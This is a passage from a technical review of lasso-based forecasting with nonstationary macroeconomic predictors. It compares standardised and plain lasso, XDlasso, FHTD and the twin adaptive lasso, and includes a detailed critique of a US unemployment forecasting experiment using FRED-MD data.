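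With cross-validation, however, the plain lasso kept its advantage only when there were fewer predictors than observations. With 360 observations and 180 predictors, its error was 1.04, against 1.05 for the standardised lasso. With 540 predictors, its error was 1.13, against 1.07 for the standardised lasso. The theorems do not explain this reversal, which suggests that the lack of theory for cross-validation matters in practice as well as mathematically.

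Real databases contain both stationary and persistent series, so the mixed designs are more relevant, and in those the standardised lasso won every comparison. It also won by a wide margin in Mei and Shi's forecasts of US unemployment from untransformed data, which the next section discusses.

### Extending the theory to local unit roots

Gao and colleagues extend the results for the standardised lasso from exact to local unit roots. The constant c in the autoregressive coefficient 1 + c/n can differ between predictors and can be negative, zero or positive, as long as it stays within fixed limits.

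The required size of λ and the bound on κ have the same order as before. The proof is harder because all past shocks have equal weight in a random walk, while a shock from k months ago has weight (1 + c/n)ᵏ in a series with a local unit root. For US unemployment, with c around −3.6, a shock from the start of the 720-month sample has less than 3% of its original weight by the end.

With this extension, the forecaster doesn't need to know which predictors have exact unit roots. This is useful because unit-root tests can give different results for the same series in different samples. Gao and colleagues examine the log earnings-price ratio of the S&P 500. For 1960–1993, its autoregressive coefficient is 0.994, and the test does not reject a unit root (p = 0.776). From 1994 to April 2025, the coefficient is 0.979, and the test rejects a unit root at the 1% level. A forecaster who relied on such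 tests would difference the ratio in the first period and keep it in levels in the second.

### Testing whether one predictor matters

A test of whether one persistent series matters has to correct the Stambaugh bias as well as the bias from the lasso's shrinkage. The Stambaugh bias skews the estimate when shocks to the predictor are correlated with the errors in the target equation, even in a small least-squares regression.

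Gao and colleagues remove both biases with a test they call XDlasso. For a predictor w, the steps are:

1. Fit the standardised lasso to the target and save the residuals û.
2. Build a less persistent version of w from its changes, using ζₜ = ρζₜ₋₁ + Δwₜ, and divide it by its standard deviation. In the simulations ρ = 1 − 5/√n.
3. Regress the result on all the other predictors with the standardised lasso, and save the residuals r.
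4. Add Σ rₜ₋₁ûₜ / Σ rₜ₋₁wₜ₋₁ to the original lasso coefficient on w.
5. Divide the corrected coefficient by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution.

The second step is the partial differencing mentioned earlier. With 600 observations ρ is about 0.80, so a shock to ζ halves in roughly three months. When w has a unit root, ζ still returns to its mean quickly, so it has little correlation with the random walks or the stationary predictors, and the regression in the third step is no longer spurious. If w is stationary, ζ behaves much like w and the procedure is close to the usual correction, so the forecaster can use the same steps in both cases.

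The next table shows how often several tests at the 5% level gave a false positive for an irrelevant unit-root predictor. The data had 150 persistent and 300 stationary predictors, and cross-validation chose the penalties.

| Observations | XDlasso | Usual lasso correction | Least squares, relevant predictors known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.4% | 50.8% | 15.7% |
| 400 | 5.1% | 66.5% | 13.4% |
| 600 | 6.6% | 74.2% | 14.4% |

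The regression in the last column has no shrinkage, so it isolates the Stambaugh bias. For a stationary predictor, XDlasso and the usual correction both had error rates between 5% and 7%. When the shocks to the predictors were correlated over time, XDlasso's error rate for the unit-root predictor rose to about 8%.

XDlasso confidence intervals are more reliable than least-squares intervals, but wider. With 600 observations, the median XDlasso interval for the unit-root coefficient was 0.099 wide, three times the width of the least-squares interval.

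The theory also requires stricter conditions than the forecasting error bound does. The errors must be unpredictable from past data and have constant variance, though Gao and colleagues expect that constant variance isn't needed. With their recommended settings, the number of relevant predictors must grow more slowly than n^(1/8), which is only 2.3 for n = 720 months.

### The objection from lags of the target

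In *Model selection for unit-root time series with many predictors*, by contrast, Huang, Ing and Tsay (2025) attribute the lasso's poor performance on nonstationary series to its internal standardisation of unit-root variables. One of the works they cite for this, *On LASSO for Predictive Regression*, finds that the plain lasso fails too, and traces the standardised lasso's failure to predictors that share a trend.

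Standardisation can, however, increase the shrinkage of the coefficient on the target's own latest value. If that value is uncorrelated with the other predictors, the standardised lasso reduces its standardised coefficient by about λ/2. The plain lasso reduces it by λ/(2σ), where σ is the target's standard deviation, so it shrinks the coefficient less when σ is above one. Leaving the target's lags unpenalised avoids the problem in both versions.

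Huang and colleagues support their criticism with a three-variable example. The target follows

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where the xs and εs are independent standard normal variables. The lasso chooses among yₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₂ and xₜ₋₁, and the correct choice is to drop only yₜ₋₂. They prove that for any sequence of penalties, the limiting lower bound on the probability of a correct choice is at most one half. Collecting more data does not solve the problem.

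The irrepresentable condition explains why. Here it requires the coefficients from regressing yₜ₋₂ on yₜ₋₁ and xₜ₋₁ to sum to less than 1. Because yₜ₋₂ equals yₜ₋₁ minus the latest change in y, the coefficient on yₜ₋₁ is almost exactly 1. The coefficient on xₜ₋₁ is random and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum is above 1 in about half of all samples. If λ is very small, the outcome depends instead on the chance covariance between the latest change in y and the next error, which is also equally likely to be positive or negative. For values of λ in between, both chance quantities matter, and the probability is still one half.

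The penalty in this example is λ Σ |βⱼ|, which does not weight the coefficients by the predictors' standard deviations. The example therefore concerns the plain lasso and cannot show that standardisation causes the failure.

In this example, standardising the penalty makes the lasso more likely to select correctly, though still not certain to. The coefficient on yₜ₋₁ becomes the correlation between yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂, which is always slightly below 1, so the condition is more likely to hold. In large samples, the probability of a correct choice is roughly three-quarters at λ = 1 and approaches about 85% as λ nears 2, where x drops out of the model.

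Mei and Shi's bound concerns the lasso's forecasts, and they do not claim that the lasso selects the right predictors. A wrong choice here does the forecast little harm. Keeping yₜ₋₂ alongside yₜ₋₁ is equivalent to adding the latest change in y as a useless predictor. Under least squares, the extra predictor raises the error variance by a fraction of about 1/n, or 0.4% with 240 months.

The loss of accuracy can be greater with many surplus lags. Huang and colleagues consider a seasonal random walk, in which each value equals the value k months earlier plus a shock. Least squares on all k lags raises the error variance by about 2k/n, compared with 2/n for least squares on the one relevant lag. With monthly seasonality (k = 12) and 240 observations, the increases are 10% and 0.8%. Knowing the right lag would therefore reduce the root mean squared error by about 4%, a useful gain but much smaller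 than the difference between the plain and standardised lasso in Mei and Shi's mixed simulations.

### Forcing in the target's lags

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, FHTD, that keeps the target in levels and does not use the lasso:

1. Put a generous number of the target's lags into the model, seven for a sample of 200.
2. Add outside predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit.
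3. Stop at the model with the lowest value of an information criterion, whose charge per coefficient rises with the number of candidates.
4. Remove any outside predictor whose deletion does not raise the criterion.
5. Remove lags of the target with small coefficients.

The lags absorb the unit roots in the first step, so the remaining search is among predictors of what is new each month. The forecaster does not have to know how many unit roots the target has. The method also handles cycles that never die out, which ordinary differencing does not remove.

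In one simulation, 10 outside predictors and 3 lags were relevant, and the outside predictors had correlations of 0.8 with one another. With 400 observations and 1,000 outside candidates, FHTD selected exactly the right model in 919 of 1,000 runs. The lasso never did, and on average it selected only one of the 13 relevant variables, almost always yₜ₋₁. In another simulation, the target had a permanent cycle about 63 observations long. FHTD selected exactly the right model in 845 of 1,000 runs, and the lasso did so in none.

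They also tried an adaptive lasso, which did no better than the ordinary lasso in the simulation with correlated predictors. It left the target's lags unpenalised in its first round but penalised them in its second, so these simulations do not test a lasso that leaves the lags unpenalised throughout, as Smeekes and Wijler's forecasting equation allows.

The differences were smaller with real data. The table gives the root mean squared errors of one-month-ahead forecasts for US housing starts (in logarithms) and US unemployment (in percentage points).

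| Method | Housing starts | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| FHTD | 0.111 | 0.135 |
| Lasso | 0.124 | 0.153 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.121 | 0.140 |
| Adaptive lasso, lags unpenalised in the first round | 0.114 | 0.139 |

FHTD's advantage over the lasso was statistically significant for both series. Its advantage over the last method was not significant for housing starts (p = 0.14) and only marginal for unemployment (p = 0.08). The housing figures all come from models with an intercept, as do the three lasso figures for unemployment. Without an intercept, the lasso's error for housing starts rose to 0.214, while FHTD's hardly changed.

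These results support treating the target's lags separately, but they do not establish whether the other predictors should be in levels. Huang and colleagues transformed the other predictors before using them, and their theory assumes those predictors are stationary. They suggest always including a few predictors known to have unit roots, along with the target's lags, but leave models with many such predictors to future work.

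The two approaches are partly complementary, because Mei and Shi's results cover many unit-root predictors while FHTD deals with the target's lags. A forecaster could leave the target's lags unpenalised and apply the standardised lasso to the other predictors in levels. Neither paper's simulations include that combination.

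## Levels, lags and factors in a test on US unemployment

A forecaster must choose the penalty, the transformations and the candidate predictors together. Mei and Shi varied all three in one experiment on US unemployment. They ran the plain and the standardised lasso on both levels and transformed data, using both a short and a long list of candidate predictors. All eight versions forecast the same months, so their errors are comparable.

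### The design

The data are monthly FRED-MD series from January 1960 to December 2019. The target is always the level of the unemployment rate one, two or three months ahead, and the test covers the 360 months from January 1990. For each of those months, Mei and Shi fitted the models to the latest 10, 20 or 30 years of data and chose λ by cross-validation with ten consecutive blocks. Their benchmarks were a random walk with drift and an autoregression.

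The short list consists of the 121 other series with no gaps over the six decades. Each enters once, with its latest value, and the list has no past values of the unemployment rate. Mei and Shi built the long list in three steps:

1. They added the unemployment rate itself.
2. They added four factors, which made 126 variables.
3. They entered each variable four times, with its values for the four most recent months. This made 126 × 4 = 504 candidates.

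Past unemployment gives the level of the target, and the factors summarise how the series move together. The extra months allow for delayed effects, such as a fall in housing permits that reduces construction jobs a few months later.

With several months of each series, the lasso can also compute changes from levels, but this takes two coefficients instead of one. Standardising the predictors increases the penalty further, because the standard deviation of a random walk over 240 months is about 6.3 times that of its monthly change. The penalty is therefore about 13 times as large as it would be if the forecaster had differenced the series first.

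Forecasters often, but not always, include the target's own past values as predictors. Gao and colleagues left out lagged inflation when they tested whether unemployment predicts inflation, because it is unclear how persistent inflation is and its lag might complicate the theory. That concern is reasonable in a hypothesis test, but a forecaster who leaves out the latest value of a persistent target loses the most useful predictor available.

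For the transformed version, Mei and Shi applied the FRED-MD codes to the 121 series but left the target in levels. The past unemployment rates in the long list evidently stayed in levels too, since differenced rates could not have improved the forecasts as much as these did. In describing the test, Mei and Shi do not say whether they computed the factors in the levels version from levels or from transformed series. The choice matters because principal components of drifting series can look like strong common factors when there are none.

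### Results one month ahead

With 20-year windows, the RMSPE was 0.149 percentage points for the autoregression and 0.154 for the random walk with drift. The table shows the lasso's errors.

| Candidates | Standardised lasso | Plain lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 121 predictors, levels | 0.145 | 0.614 |
| 121 predictors, transformed | 0.647 | 0.632 |
| 504 predictors, levels | 0.128 | 0.766 |
| 504 predictors, transformed | 0.133 | 0.238 |

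Mei and Shi found that, with the short list of predictors, transforming the data more than quadrupled the standardised lasso's error. That result alone would overstate the harm of transformation, because the regression is unbalanced. Most of the predictors are differenced while the target is not, and the list has no past unemployment rate to make up for the lost levels.

The number of predictors the lasso kept is consistent with this explanation. Of 121 candidates, the standardised lasso kept about 23 on average in levels and 62 after transformation. No small group of transformed series could follow the target, so cross-validation chose a light penalty and a large model. The forecasts still stayed too high or too low for long stretches.

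With 30-year windows, the same short transformed list gave an RMSPE of 1.920. Most of that error came from the 2000s, when the RMSPE was 3.186 and the mean absolute error was 0.820. The mean squared error cannot exceed the largest absolute error times the mean absolute error, so at least one forecast in that decade missed by more than 12 percentage points (3.186² / 0.820 = 12.4).

Non-borrowed bank reserves are a likely cause. They fell below zero in early 2008, when banks were borrowing heavily from the Federal Reserve. The suggested transformation starts from the ratio of each month's value to the previous month's, which becomes extreme when the values are close to zero. The standardised lasso kept this series in 87% of the 30-year windows. Treating extreme values as missing, as Stock and Watson do, might have prevented the problem, which has little to do with whether differencing is generally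 a good idea.

Adding past unemployment, factors and extra months to the list of predictors recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost by transforming the data. The error on transformed data was 0.133, only 0.005 above the error in levels. The lasso also kept fewer predictors than it did with the shorter list, about 10 in levels and 23 after transformation, although it had four times as many candidates.

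### What each lasso selected

Mei and Shi also counted how often each lasso selected each series. The table below lists the ten series selected most often in the 360 one-month forecasts from levels, with 20-year windows and the short list.

| Standardised lasso | Times selected | Plain lasso | Times selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for unemployment benefit | 360 | Monetary base | 360 |
| Unemployed for 15 weeks or more | 360 | Business inventories | 360 |
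| Unemployed for 5 to 14 weeks | 360 | New claims for unemployment benefit | 360 |
| Unemployed for under 5 weeks | 353 | Manufacturing and trade sales | 356 |
| Help-wanted index | 314 | Consumer loans and leases | 342 |
| Overtime hours in manufacturing | 297 | Unfilled orders for durable goods | 315 |
| Retail employment | 262 | Non-borrowed bank reserves | 306 |
| Unemployed for 27 weeks or more | 256 | Consumer motor vehicle loans | 301 |
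| Construction employment | 215 | Unemployed for 15 weeks or more | 294 |
| Housing permits in the West | 200 | Total payroll employment | 275 |

Nine of the standardised lasso's top ten predictors are labour-market series, compared with three of the plain lasso's. The plain lasso's top ten includes eight of the nine series with the largest standard deviations in the database, as one would expect from a penalty that does not adjust for units.

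The ten series with code 1 show this more directly, because they are identical in the levels and transformed data. With 20-year windows, the plain lasso never selected any of them from the levels, but it kept 7.5 of the ten on average when the other series were transformed. The number it selected from the 50 series with code 5 fell from 8.4 to 0.6, because monthly growth rates are tiny numbers. The plain lasso's increased use of code 1 series is mostly due to scale, but some of it reflects the larger models that the transformed data required, since the standardised lasso also kept more of these series after transformation, 6.0 instead of 2.3.

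Scale also explains why the long list of predictors helped the plain lasso with transformed data and hurt it with levels. The unemployment rate varies by a few percentage points, which is large compared with monthly growth rates but negligible compared with the monetary base in levels. The plain lasso can therefore easily keep past unemployment when the data are transformed. Its errors with levels swung most widely between 2008 and 2016, when the Federal Reserve's asset purchases multiplied the monetary base. The plain lasso selected the monetary base in every window.

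### A near-copy of the unemployment rate

Mei and Shi take the standardised lasso's choices as a sign of economic relevance, but the way the unemployment rate is calculated also offers a simpler explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the rate as the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the civilian labour force. The three series that count people unemployed for under 5 weeks, for 5 to 14 weeks and for 15 weeks or more add up to the numerator of the rate, apart from small differences in seasonal adjustment.

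Suppose 9 million people are unemployed in a labour force of 150 million, a rate of 6%. Each additional million unemployed people raises the rate by about 0.67 percentage points, however long they have been out of work. A regression can therefore track the rate by giving all three series a coefficient of 0.67 per million.

This works less well as the labour force grows. If the labour force reaches 165 million and the rate is still 6%, 9.9 million people are unemployed and the regression gives 6.6%. FRED-MD also contains the size of the labour force, so the regression can subtract 0.04 percentage points for each million people above 150 million, which brings the figure back to 6%. If the rate is 8% instead, the same formula gives 8.2%. A combination of the levels in the short list therefore closely approximates the latest unemployment rate.

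The transformation codes turn the duration series into monthly growth rates, from which the lasso cannot reconstruct the number of unemployed people. Much of the large gap on the short list, 0.145 against 0.647, therefore probably comes from comparing a list that nearly contains the current unemployment rate with one that does not. The gap does not show that the levels of 121 different economic series are useful.

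Huang and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Their unemployment forecasts used six lags of the rate in levels and six lags of each of 124 transformed FRED-MD series, 750 candidates in all. Besides lags of the unemployment rate, FHTD selected only employment in goods-producing industries, average weekly hours in manufacturing and new housing permits when applied to the full sample. None of these measures the number of unemployed people. The support is only indirect because the duration series in that test were transformed and so could not have replaced the rate.

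The test is still valid despite the copy. A forecaster at the end of the month can use the duration series, and new claims for unemployment benefits add information that the unemployment rate does not contain. But a forecaster who already includes past unemployment should expect a much smaller gain from levels than the short list suggests.

### Longer horizons and different windows

The next table gives the standardised lasso's errors for every horizon and window over the whole test period. It leaves out the short transformed list, whose error was never below 0.5.

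| Months ahead | Window | Autoregression | 121 predictors, levels | 504 predictors, levels | 504 predictors, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 20 years | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 30 years | 0.144 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 10 years | 0.214 | 0.195 | 0.186 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 20 years | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.176 |
| 2 | 30 years | 0.199 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
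| 3 | 10 years | 0.281 | 0.266 | 0.264 | 0.266 |
| 3 | 20 years | 0.262 | 0.242 | 0.245 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 30 years | 0.255 | 0.225 | 0.213 | 0.218 |

With the long list, the standardised lasso beat the autoregression in all nine rows, whether or not the data were in levels. Levels beat transformed data in eight rows, usually by 2% to 9%.

The exception is the three-month-ahead forecast with 20-year windows, where the error was 0.212 with transformed data and 0.245 with levels. This is the largest gap between the two long lists in the table. It comes entirely from the 2000s, when the error was 0.212 with transformed data and 0.311 with levels. Levels did slightly better in the 1990s and the 2010s.

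A few large misses probably account for the result. For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is about 80% of the RMSPE. In the 2000s this ratio was 77% for the transformed data but only 59% for the levels, which indicates that the levels forecasts were usually close but occasionally very wrong. Over the whole test period, the levels forecasts had the lower mean absolute error, 0.166 against 0.174. A single miss of about 2.3 percentage points could account for the whole difference in RMSPE.

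Large misses still count against the levels forecasts, because a forecaster may care most about them, especially if they come in a recession. But the result depends on the window as well as the data. With 30-year windows, the error in levels falls to 0.213, almost the same as the best result from transformed data, although nobody would have known in 1990 which window to use.

### Results by decade

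A breakdown of the one-month forecasts with 20-year windows shows how much the benchmark affects the conclusion.

| Method | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.163 |
| Standardised lasso, 121 predictors, levels | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Standardised lasso, 504 predictors, levels | 0.131 | 0.122 | 0.133 |
| Standardised lasso, 504 predictors, transformed | 0.133 | 0.122 | 0.145 |

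With the short list in levels, the lasso forecast less accurately than the autoregression in the 1990s and the 2000s, even though its predictors included a near-copy of the current unemployment rate and more than a hundred other series. The autoregression used only a few past values of the rate. The lasso was more accurate over the full period only because the autoregression did unusually badly in the 2010s. With ten-year windows, the autoregression's error in that decade was 0.160, compared with 0.151 for the random walk.

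The long list in levels beat the autoregression by 5% in the 1990s, 16% in the 2000s and 18% in the 2010s. The advantage of levels over transformed data was much less steady, at 0.002, zero and 0.012 in the same decades.

Mei and Shi report that, in levels, the long list beat the short list in 29 of 36 comparisons. These are not independent, because nine cover the full period, which combines the three decades, and the rest use the same 360 months with different windows and horizons. A model that happened to forecast the 2008 recession well would win many of the comparisons.

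### How much the differences mean

The published tables give no standard errors or significance tests, so it is hard to know which differences are larger than chance would produce. A rough calculation for the one-month forecasts with 20-year windows gives some idea. Suppose the errors are normal and independent from month to month, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.8. The differences in mean squared error are then:

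- about 4.5 standard errors between the autoregression and the long list in levels;
- about 1.2 standard errors between the two long lists, levels and transformed;
- about 0.9 standard errors between the autoregression and the short list in levels.

Under these assumptions, only the first difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. The second would reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors only if the correlation were above 0.93, which is possible for two forecasts that share so much information. Occasional large errors would make all three comparisons less certain.

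Huang and colleagues' tests on their own unemployment forecasts show how much that correlation matters. They compared FHTD, which had an RMSPE of 0.135, with three methods whose RMSPEs were 0.139 or 0.140. The p-values ranged from below 0.005 to 0.35. The RMSPEs alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a gap of 0.005 is convincing or meaningless.

The test also uses data that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Business sales and inventories appear about six weeks after the month they cover, and the government revises payroll employment repeatedly. It publishes the unemployment rate within days of the month's end and hardly revises it. The autoregression uses only the unemployment rate, so its results would change little in real time, while the lasso's could get worse. The standardised lasso may be affected less than the plain lasso because several of the series it selects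 most often, including benefit claims and unemployment by duration, also appear quickly.

The end date matters even more. In April 2020, US unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%, so a random walk, which forecasts no change, would have missed by 10.4 percentage points. The square of that one error is about 13 times the random walk's total squared error over all 360 months of Mei and Shi's test.

*4Cast Lab* (2026) presents a forecasting application and includes a test on US unemployment from April 2010 to August 2025. The random walk's one-month RMSPE was 0.824. April 2020 accounts for about 86% of the mean squared error behind that figure, so a comparison that includes 2020 mostly measures how each method handled that month. At horizons from one month to a year, the linear models that cross-validation selected had errors 9% to 35% higher than the random walk's, though none of the differences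 was statistically significant. These models used only the past year of unemployment rates, so the test does not show whether a long list of other predictors would have helped.

### Separating the effects

Standardising had the clearest effect. Over the full test period, the standardised lasso beat the plain lasso in all 27 comparisons that used levels or the long list, often by a factor of three or more. On the short transformed list, it won with ten-year windows and lost with longer ones, but neither version produced a usable forecast there.

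The benefit of including past unemployment is almost as clear, although Mei and Shi never added it on its own. On the transformed data, the long list reduced the one-month error from 0.647 to 0.133. Earlier months of the differenced series are no more persistent than the latest month, and neither are factors extracted from them. Only the past unemployment rates could have supplied the missing level, so they must account for most of the improvement.

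Once the model includes past unemployment, keeping the other predictors in levels lowers the forecast error by about 4% one month ahead with 20-year windows. Levels help fairly consistently across horizons and windows, but a gain of this size could be due to chance. The evidence for levels is therefore modest, and forecasters have little reason to abandon transformed predictors that already work.

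The experiment cannot separate the effect of the factors from that of the extra months, because both were added at the same time. With data in levels and 20-year windows, about 56% of the predictors that the lasso kept from the long list were values from before the latest month, so it did use the extra history. The published counts do not show how often it chose a factor. Huang and colleagues used no factors, and their lasso had an error of 0.153 with transformed predictors and past unemployment in levels. Mei and Shi's lasso had an error of 0.133 or 0.134 with the long transformed list and the two longer windows. But Huang and colleagues also chose λ with an information criterion and tested a different period, so the gap may have nothing to do with factors.

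Two more runs would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. One would add a single past value of unemployment to the short list, both in levels and in transformed form. The other would remove from the levels the duration series, the labour force and total employment, since the labour force minus total employment also gives the number of unemployed people. If the levels still forecast well without these series, their accuracy would come from the rest of the database.

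Mei and Shi also did not try differencing the target, the other standard way to balance the regression. *A Data-Adaptive Factor Model Using Composite Quantile Approach* (2025) differences the unemployment rate and forecasts it up to December 2019 with factors from transformed FRED-MD series. A lasso on the same differenced target would be a fairer benchmark for levels than the short transformed list.

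Even then, the result would apply to only one set of transformations. *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (2025) finds 15 series whose suggested transformation codes differ between FRED-MD and its quarterly companion, FRED-QD. Housing starts, for example, are put into logarithms in both databases but differenced only in the quarterly one. Following the monthly codes, Mei and Shi took logarithms of ten series without differencing them. These were among the few slow-moving predictors left in the transformed data, and the standardised lasso kept six of them on average with the short list and 20-year windows.

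## Predictors that share a long-run trend

The error bounds for the lasso with persistent predictors rest on the assumption that those predictors are not cointegrated, but many series in macroeconomic databases are. For example, interest rates at different maturities share trends, as do price indices for overlapping baskets of goods. Chen and colleagues prove that when predictors are cointegrated, the standardised lasso can fail to recover the true coefficients, no matter how many months of data the forecaster has.

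### How the lasso loses a gap

Suppose xᵇ is a random walk, xᵃ equals xᵇ plus a stationary gap v, and only the gap predicts the target:

yₜ₊₁ = xᵃₜ − xᵇₜ + uₜ₊₁ = vₜ + uₜ₊₁

The true coefficients on the two series are 1 and −1. Suppose also that the gap, the error u and the monthly shocks to xᵇ each have variance 1, and that the forecaster has 400 months of data.

The gap has a standard deviation of 1, but each series has one of about √(400/6), or 8.2, and the lasso penalises each series separately. If it gives them coefficients of c and −c, the shared trend cancels. Apart from the variance of u, the lasso then minimises

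(1 − c)² + 2 × 8.2 × λc

The solution is c = 1 − 8.2λ, so at λ = 0.1 the coefficients shrink to about 0.18 and −0.18. Once λ passes about 0.12, the lasso drops xᵇ and leaves xᵃ with a coefficient below 0.01, which is effectively zero. At λ = 0.1, a stationary predictor with variance one and a true coefficient of 1 would have an estimated coefficient of 0.95.

The lasso penalizes a gap more heavily than an ordinary predictor, by a factor equal to the sum of the two series' standard deviations divided by the gap's. That factor is about 16 here, but it can be smaller for real series. If two interest rates each had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and their gap had a standard deviation of 1.2, the factor would be 5.

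With a smaller λ, the lasso keeps the gap but also selects irrelevant predictors. The table shows how much each choice of λ adds to the forecast error variance, which would be 1 if the forecaster knew the coefficients. The calculation assumes that the irrelevant predictors are uncorrelated in the sample.

| λ | Signal lost from the gap | Noise from 10 irrelevant predictors | Noise from 300 irrelevant predictors |
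|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.010 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

With ten irrelevant predictors, setting λ close to zero adds about 2.5% to the forecast error. With 300, even the best λ, near 0.05, adds about 48%. If the gap itself were a predictor, λ = 0.2 would add only about 2%.

More data would not keep the gap in the model. A cut-off of two standard errors requires λ = 4/√n, and the standard deviation of a random walk is about √(n/6). Their product is about 1.6 for every n, and 1 − 1.6 is negative, so the lasso still drops the gap. Chen and colleagues' proof, which is by contradiction, lets λ shrink more slowly than 1/√n, as the theory for other predictors requires. If the lasso's estimates approached 1 and −1, the penalty on them would then grow without limit, while setting both to zero would keep the lasso's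 objective no larger than the variance of the target.

Without standardisation, the lasso keeps the gap only if λ is small. The plain lasso gives c = 1 − λ in this example, so λ = 0.1 would leave coefficients of 0.9 and −0.9. But, as explained earlier, it needs a λ of about 1.6 to keep out irrelevant random walks, and that sets both coefficients to zero, so the gap disappears as before.

The lasso can also fail in this way with more than two series. Chen and colleagues prove that it does whenever smaller coefficients on the cointegrated series would give the target the same long-run trend, and they say that similar arguments apply to ridge regression and the elastic net. In the example, ridge regression on standardised predictors with λ = 0.1 would shrink the coefficients to about 0.07 and −0.07.

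### When the target shares the trend

The lasso does much better if the shared trend is the target's own. Suppose the target closes a tenth of its gap with a predictor x each month:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.1(yₜ − xₜ) + uₜ₊₁ = 0.9yₜ + 0.1xₜ + uₜ₊₁

Both coefficients are positive, so if the two series have the same standard deviation, the penalty is the same for coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 as for 1 and 0. Dropping x therefore does not reduce the penalty.

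Differencing the target but not the predictors brings the problem back, because the coefficients become −0.1 and 0.1. With 400 months, unit-variance shocks and λ = 0.1, the lasso then keeps only about 0.02 of the 0.1 on x. Leaving yₜ unpenalised protects the target's level from shrinkage, but the lasso can then avoid part of the penalty by dropping x, and it keeps about 0.06 of x's coefficient. This matters less than in the first example, since losing x altogether would raise the error variance by about 10%.

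### Running the adaptive lasso twice

*On LASSO for Predictive Regression* proposes a remedy for a fixed number of predictors, the twin adaptive lasso. It has four steps:

1. Run least squares on all the predictors.
2. Fit the adaptive lasso, dividing the penalty on each coefficient by its least-squares estimate.
3. Run least squares again on the predictors that survive.
4. Fit the adaptive lasso again with the new estimates.

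Least squares estimates all the coefficients jointly, so it can estimate those on a relevant pair of predictors with a shared trend as roughly 1 and −1. Because these estimates are far from zero, the adaptive lasso penalises both coefficients lightly, even though each series is a random walk.

The second round is needed because of irrelevant cointegrated pairs. The first-round estimate for an irrelevant random walk with no cointegrated partner is of order 1/n, or 1/400 here, so its penalty is heavy enough to remove it. When the random walk does have a partner, the effects of the two series are hard to separate by least squares, and the estimates are larger, of order 1/√n, or 1/20. The penalty is then 20 times lighter, and one of the two series may stay in the model.

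*On LASSO for Predictive Regression* proves, however, that the probability of the first round keeping every predictor in an irrelevant group goes to zero as the sample grows. Two irrelevant partners together act like the stationary gap between them, and the penalty is heavy enough to remove an irrelevant stationary predictor. Any irrelevant predictor that remains enters the second round without its partner. Its least-squares estimate is then of order 1/n, which is small enough for the adaptive lasso to remove it.

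The paper tests this in simulations with eight predictors, including one relevant and one irrelevant cointegrated pair. The table shows how often each method dropped both members of the irrelevant pair, and the mean squared forecast errors.

| Method | Both dropped, n = 200 | Both dropped, n = 800 | Forecast error, n = 200 | Forecast error, n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised lasso | 2% | 22% | 1.075 | 1.049 |
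| Adaptive lasso | 27% | 66% | 1.063 | 1.004 |
| Twin adaptive lasso | 52% | 99% | 1.060 | 1.000 |
| Least squares | – | – | 1.082 | 1.005 |
| Oracle estimator | – | – | 1.045 | 0.993 |

The second round greatly improves selection but barely changes the forecasts. With 800 observations, even the standardised lasso is only about 5% less accurate than the twin adaptive lasso. The coefficients on the relevant pair are 0.3 and −0.3, so the gap between them contributes only about 0.09 to the variance of the target, and missing it could not add much more than that to any method's mean squared forecast error.

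The differences are larger in the paper's forecasts of excess returns on the S&P 500, which use 12 predictors and data from 1945 to 2012. The twin adaptive lasso had a root mean squared error of 0.36 three years ahead, with ten-year windows and cross-validation, compared with 0.42 for the standardised lasso. The standardised lasso was slightly more accurate one month ahead, and 7% more accurate one year ahead with 15-year windows. The test covers fewer than 20 separate three-year periods, so even the largest of these differences is weak evidence.

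The twin adaptive lasso cannot start from least squares when predictors outnumber observations. Starting from the lasso does not work either, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the lasso's mistakes then carry over to the adaptive lasso.

*Beyond the Oracle Property* (2025) shows that the adaptive lasso's good theoretical properties can be a poor guide to how it performs in real samples. If the forecaster sets the penalty high enough to remove every irrelevant predictor as the sample grows, the method can miss relevant coefficients that a lighter penalty would detect. The results extend to predictors with local unit roots, so they don't depend on the trends being exact random walks.

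*Detecting Sparse Cointegration* presents a method for checking whether a target shares a trend with a few of many candidate series. The method selects the candidates with the adaptive lasso, then uses an information criterion to check whether the remaining error is stationary. This can help a forecaster find a long-run relationship for the target, but finding two predictors whose gap forecasts a stationary target is a different problem.

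### Putting levels and changes in one equation

Smeekes and Wijler (2021), in *An automated approach towards sparse single-equation cointegration modelling*, difference the target but keep the levels of all the series as predictors, alongside their changes. Econometricians call this an error-correction model. Leaving out the intercept and a time trend, their equation is

Δyₜ = Σ δⱼzⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + Σ πₖwₖₜ + εₜ

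The zs are last month's levels of the target and the other series. The ws are this month's changes in the other series and earlier changes in all of them. The method, called SPECS, minimises

Σ εₜ² + λ₁ Σ ωᵢ|γᵢ| + λ₂ √(Σ δⱼ²)

where the γs are all the δs and πs together. Each weight ωᵢ is a power of 1/|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is a first-round estimate from ridge regression. The last term is a group penalty that can remove all the levels at once, leaving an ordinary model in differences.

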